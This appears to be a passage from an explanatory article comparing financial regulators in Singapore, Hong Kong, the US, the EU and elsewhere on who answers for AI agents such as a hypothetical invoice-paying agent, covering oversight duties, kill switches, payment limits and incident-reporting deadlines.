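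Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* confirms that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) guidelines explicitly include AI agents. Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and capability by 7 October 2028. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms answer for AI in the services they deliver, even if another party developed or runs it. In Singapore, as in London, the invented bank could not shift responsibility to its language model supplier.

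MAS has gone further than the UK regulators on how to control an agent. In July it published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, with banks and technology companies. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed actions before it takes them. Companies have tested these checkpoints in payments and other areas. For the invoice agent, a checkpoint might compare each payment with the customer's mandate and the hourly limit, then release it, refuse it or send it to a person. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework also covers when human oversight should start and what to record.

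This leaves open what a named manager has to do. The framework came from industry, and MAS calls it a potential approach. Tan reports that MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance about agents would be useful. On 18 November its chairman made safe transactions by agents one of three national AI "missions" for finance (Gan (2026), in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*), so more detail seems likely.

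Singapore's penalties come from other laws. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2022, MAS can ban someone who is not fit and proper from managing a financial firm or from certain jobs in one, such as handling funds or administering critical systems. An engineer who recklessly removed the agent's payment limit could therefore face a ban, even if never identified as a senior manager.

### Two systems in Hong Kong

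Hong Kong's "managers-in-charge" regime would not govern the invoice agent, although summaries of accountability rules often present it as the local version of the SM&CR. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) created the regime in 2016 for brokers, fund managers and similar companies. They must name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, including key business lines, information technology, risk, compliance and money-laundering prevention.

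The invented bank would deal mainly with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks. Under the Banking Ordinance, a bank must tell the HKMA who is principally responsible for each material line of business, for computer systems and for several control functions. The bank would probably have to name both its head of payments and its head of technology. The HKMA approves directors and chief executives, but the bank only has to notify it of these managers. The Ordinance makes managers criminally liable for some of a bank's breaches, but it has no general duty of responsibility like the one in the UK.

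Raymond Chan, head of enforcement at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), said AI now sometimes makes decisions instead of merely assisting. If the HKMA finds fault with a bank's internal controls, he said, it will never accept the excuse that the machine caused the problem (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026). Earlier guidance on generative AI, which Shen reported in the South China Morning Post, said boards and senior management should "remain accountable for all the GenAI-driven decisions and processes". The guidance leaves each bank to decide which of them answers for which decision.

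The regulator is also encouraging banks to use agents against financial crime. In a circular about monitoring suspicious activity, HKMA (2026) announced a 23 June workshop on agents and told banks to keep their implementation plans under review. In HKMA documents, the abbreviation "AI" often means "authorized institution", which is a bank.

A broker's trading agent would come under Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC). In November 2024 the SFC told brokers and fund managers to treat using a language model for investment recommendations as high-risk and to keep a human in the loop. If a firm failed to do this, the manager in charge of that business line would be the obvious person to explain why.

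### American supervisors without a map

The United States has no general senior manager regime. If the agent paid a fraudster from a New York account, a bank regulator would work out afterwards who was involved. Federal law lets it fine directors, officers and employees, or ban them from banking, for breaking the law or for unsafe practices. To ban someone, it must also show a harmful effect or a personal benefit, together with dishonesty or a "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's soundness. A head of payments who had missed one weakness would probably not be banned, but one who had ignored a clerk's warnings for months might be.

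US regulators have imposed large penalties on executives even without a regime. John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, agreed in 2020 to pay $17.5 million and never work in banking again, after staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. His settlement came more than three years after the bank's own in 2016. A responsibilities map would have shortened only part of the investigation, because investigators would still have had to establish what each executive knew.

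American brokers come closer to having named supervisors. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that regulates them, requires each broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance and to designate a registered supervisor for each type of business. Anyone mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm must also register with FINRA as a securities trader. An engineer might therefore need to pass an exam to build a share-trading agent, but not to build the invoice agent.

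FINRA treats its rules as technologically neutral, so they apply to generative AI as they would to any other tool (FINRA's *GenAI*). FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) describes risks specific to agents, such as acting without human approval, exceeding the authority the user intended, and taking steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider which systems an agent can reach, where a person should intervene, and how to record and restrict the agent's actions.

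FINRA's later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, gives the example of agents that devise trading strategies and execute them with varying levels of human oversight. FINRA asked firms to describe their own agents to help it develop future guidance. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported that limits on authority and strong logs were becoming baseline expectations, but that formal rule changes had not yet appeared.

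The law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* that software that only drafts text mostly raises questions about communications, but software that acts is a core supervisory concern. This is persuasive for firms but less so for individual supervisors, because the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC penalise someone for failing to supervise "another person" who breaks the law, and an agent is not a person. The SEC would have to find a human under the supervisor's control who had broken the law, such as the employee who released the agent, or rely on a different rule. FINRA has more scope to act, because Rule 3110 also requires adequate systems and procedures.

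### The board's duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers the technology that financial firms depend on, whether or not it uses AI. Article 5 gives the management body, usually the board, ultimate responsibility for technology risk. The board must approve and oversee the firm's arrangements for managing that risk and keep its own knowledge of it up to date. The firm must also create a role to monitor its technology suppliers or give that job to a member of senior management.

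If the bank's Frankfurt subsidiary used the invoice agent, its whole board would be accountable under DORA for keeping the agent's technology under control. National authorities must be able to penalise board members and other responsible individuals, within the limits of national law. DORA also covers payment and e-money companies, so their directors have explicit duties that the SM&CR does not impose on their British counterparts.

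The EU has started to introduce individual responsibility at banks. A 2024 amendment to its banking directive requires banks to keep statements of the duties of executive directors, senior managers and heads of key functions, and a map of those duties. Member states were supposed to apply it from January 2026. The documents resemble those required under the SM&CR, but the directive did not add a British-style duty of responsibility. The Frankfurt head of payments may therefore have a statement that mentions the agent, but not face a fine merely because a breach occurred in payments and they had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

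The EU's AI Act bases its strictest duties on what an AI system is used for. Two financial uses are high-risk: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Paying invoices is not high-risk, regardless of the amount. If the bank let the agent decide whether a self-employed baker could have an overdraft, the agent would probably become high-risk. Making the same decision about a limited company would not make it high-risk, because the creditworthiness category covers only individuals.

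A firm that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer", and Article 26 requires it to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The system's design must allow these people to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. They need not approve each decision, but assigning oversight to an employee who can see overdraft offers and has no power to reverse them would not satisfy the Act.

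A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not make the person overseeing the system personally liable. A bank that uses a general-purpose language model to decide on consumer loans can become the "provider" of a high-risk system rather than only its deployer, with heavier duties on testing and documentation.

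These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the EU postponed them in a regulation published on 24 July, which took effect three days later. The new date for the credit and insurance uses is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Older articles, and contracts based on them, may still give the August date. The dates for DORA's duties have not changed.

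The EU is also ahead of the UK in designating critical suppliers. In November 2025 its financial supervisors designated 19 companies as critical technology providers under DORA, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 is mainly a language model company, but a bank may well access its model through one of those cloud services.

### Which differences change the outcome

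Whether a rule is binding matters less to the bank than to the individual. A bank that wants to keep its Singapore licence will follow MAS guidelines even though ignoring them is not an offence, because MAS can demand improvements or restrict its business. An individual can more easily argue that a guideline did not create a personal duty. MAS would then have to rely on a separate law and show that the person was unfit or had broken a binding requirement.

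A ban can easily cost a manager more than a fine. If the head of payments earns £300,000, a fine of 15%, the proportion the PRA started from in the TSB case, would be £45,000. A ban that kept the same person out of comparable work for two years would cost up to £600,000 in pay. Australia's regime can therefore be harsh even though it rarely allows a fine. A foreign regulator's findings can also count against the manager in the UK, because the FCA considers them when it assesses whether someone is fit to be a senior manager.

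When a board shares responsibility, each director can blame the others, as British bankers blamed their committees before the SM&CR. But a board also controls the budget, so directors who answer for the risk themselves have a reason to listen when the head of payments asks for four more people to review payments. The strongest arrangement has both a named executive who answers for the agent and a board with its own duty to challenge that executive. UK banks can already do this, and the new EU statements bring European banks closer to it.

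The biggest practical difference may be timing. The British, Irish and Australian regimes require a bank to decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. An American regulator can be just as severe afterwards, but by then the agent may have been running for two years without anyone feeling responsible for its limits. An American bank can prevent this with little effort by writing its own statement of responsibilities.

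### Run from London, booked in Sydney

Suppose the agent's software and the head of payments stay in London, but the agent pays invoices from accounts at the bank's Sydney branch. Bankers say these payments are "booked" in Sydney, meaning the branch records them in its books. Staff in London set the £10,000 limit. The agent pays a forged invoice, and an Australian customer loses money.

Regulators in both the UK and Australia can hold someone to account. The branch and the bank are the same company, so the FCA and PRA can ask whether the bank controlled its business properly. The SM&CR has no territorial limit for senior managers of a UK bank, although it leaves out many junior staff who work abroad and do not deal with UK customers. APRA and ASIC can question the accountable person for the Australian branch. Neither country's regulators have to wait for the other's, and a penalty in one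 country does not rule out a penalty in the other. The Australian Act has sections on conflicts with "corresponding foreign laws", but two requirements to take reasonable steps would seldom conflict.

If the bank owned a Sydney subsidiary instead, the customer's contract would be with a separate company that had its own licence and board. The London head office would in effect be that company's supplier. The subsidiary's executives would have to test the agent on Australian invoices and monitor head office's work, just as head office should do with the language model company. Head office's approval would be as weak a defence for them as a supplier's assurance.

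The London manager may also be named on responsibility charts in other countries. Under Singapore's guidelines and Hong Kong's managers-in-charge regime, responsibility depends on who actually runs a function, and both allow for managers based abroad. If the London head of payments sets the limits for a Singapore business, the firm there may have to identify that person as one of its senior managers. Three or four regulators could then ask about the same decision on a payment limit.

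The worst arrangement is to make a local executive accountable for the agent without giving them the means to control it. When it is 10 a.m. in Sydney in December, it is 11 p.m. in London. If the agent started misdirecting payments then, and only London's day staff could stop it, it could make another 3,500 payments, worth £5.25 million at the average size, before the Sydney office closed at 5 p.m. The Australian accountable person needs a switch that stops the agent in Australia without affecting other countries, and the power to set a lower limit than London's.

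Trading raises the same problem. If the bank's agent in London buys American shares through the group's New York broker, the SEC's market access rule requires the broker, with limited exceptions, to keep direct and exclusive control of its own safeguards. The London office can add its own checks but cannot take over the broker's.

The AI Act covers a deployer with no office in the EU if people use the system's output there. From December 2027, it would cover a credit decision that the agent makes in London about a self-employed baker in Dublin. The London bank would need someone with the authority to override the decision.

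For each country, the bank should record who set the limit, who can lower it, who can stop the agent at any hour, and where the logs are. It should also check that a foreign supervisor can see those logs and that local secrecy law lets customers' invoices leave the country. Singapore's Banking Act, for example, restricts what a bank may disclose about its customers.

The record also needs to list who notifies each regulator, because the deadlines differ. MAS expects notice of a serious technology failure within an hour of discovery. Under DORA, a firm must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. APRA allows up to 72 hours for a material operational incident. A London team that waits for its morning meeting to report a failure could miss Singapore's deadline.
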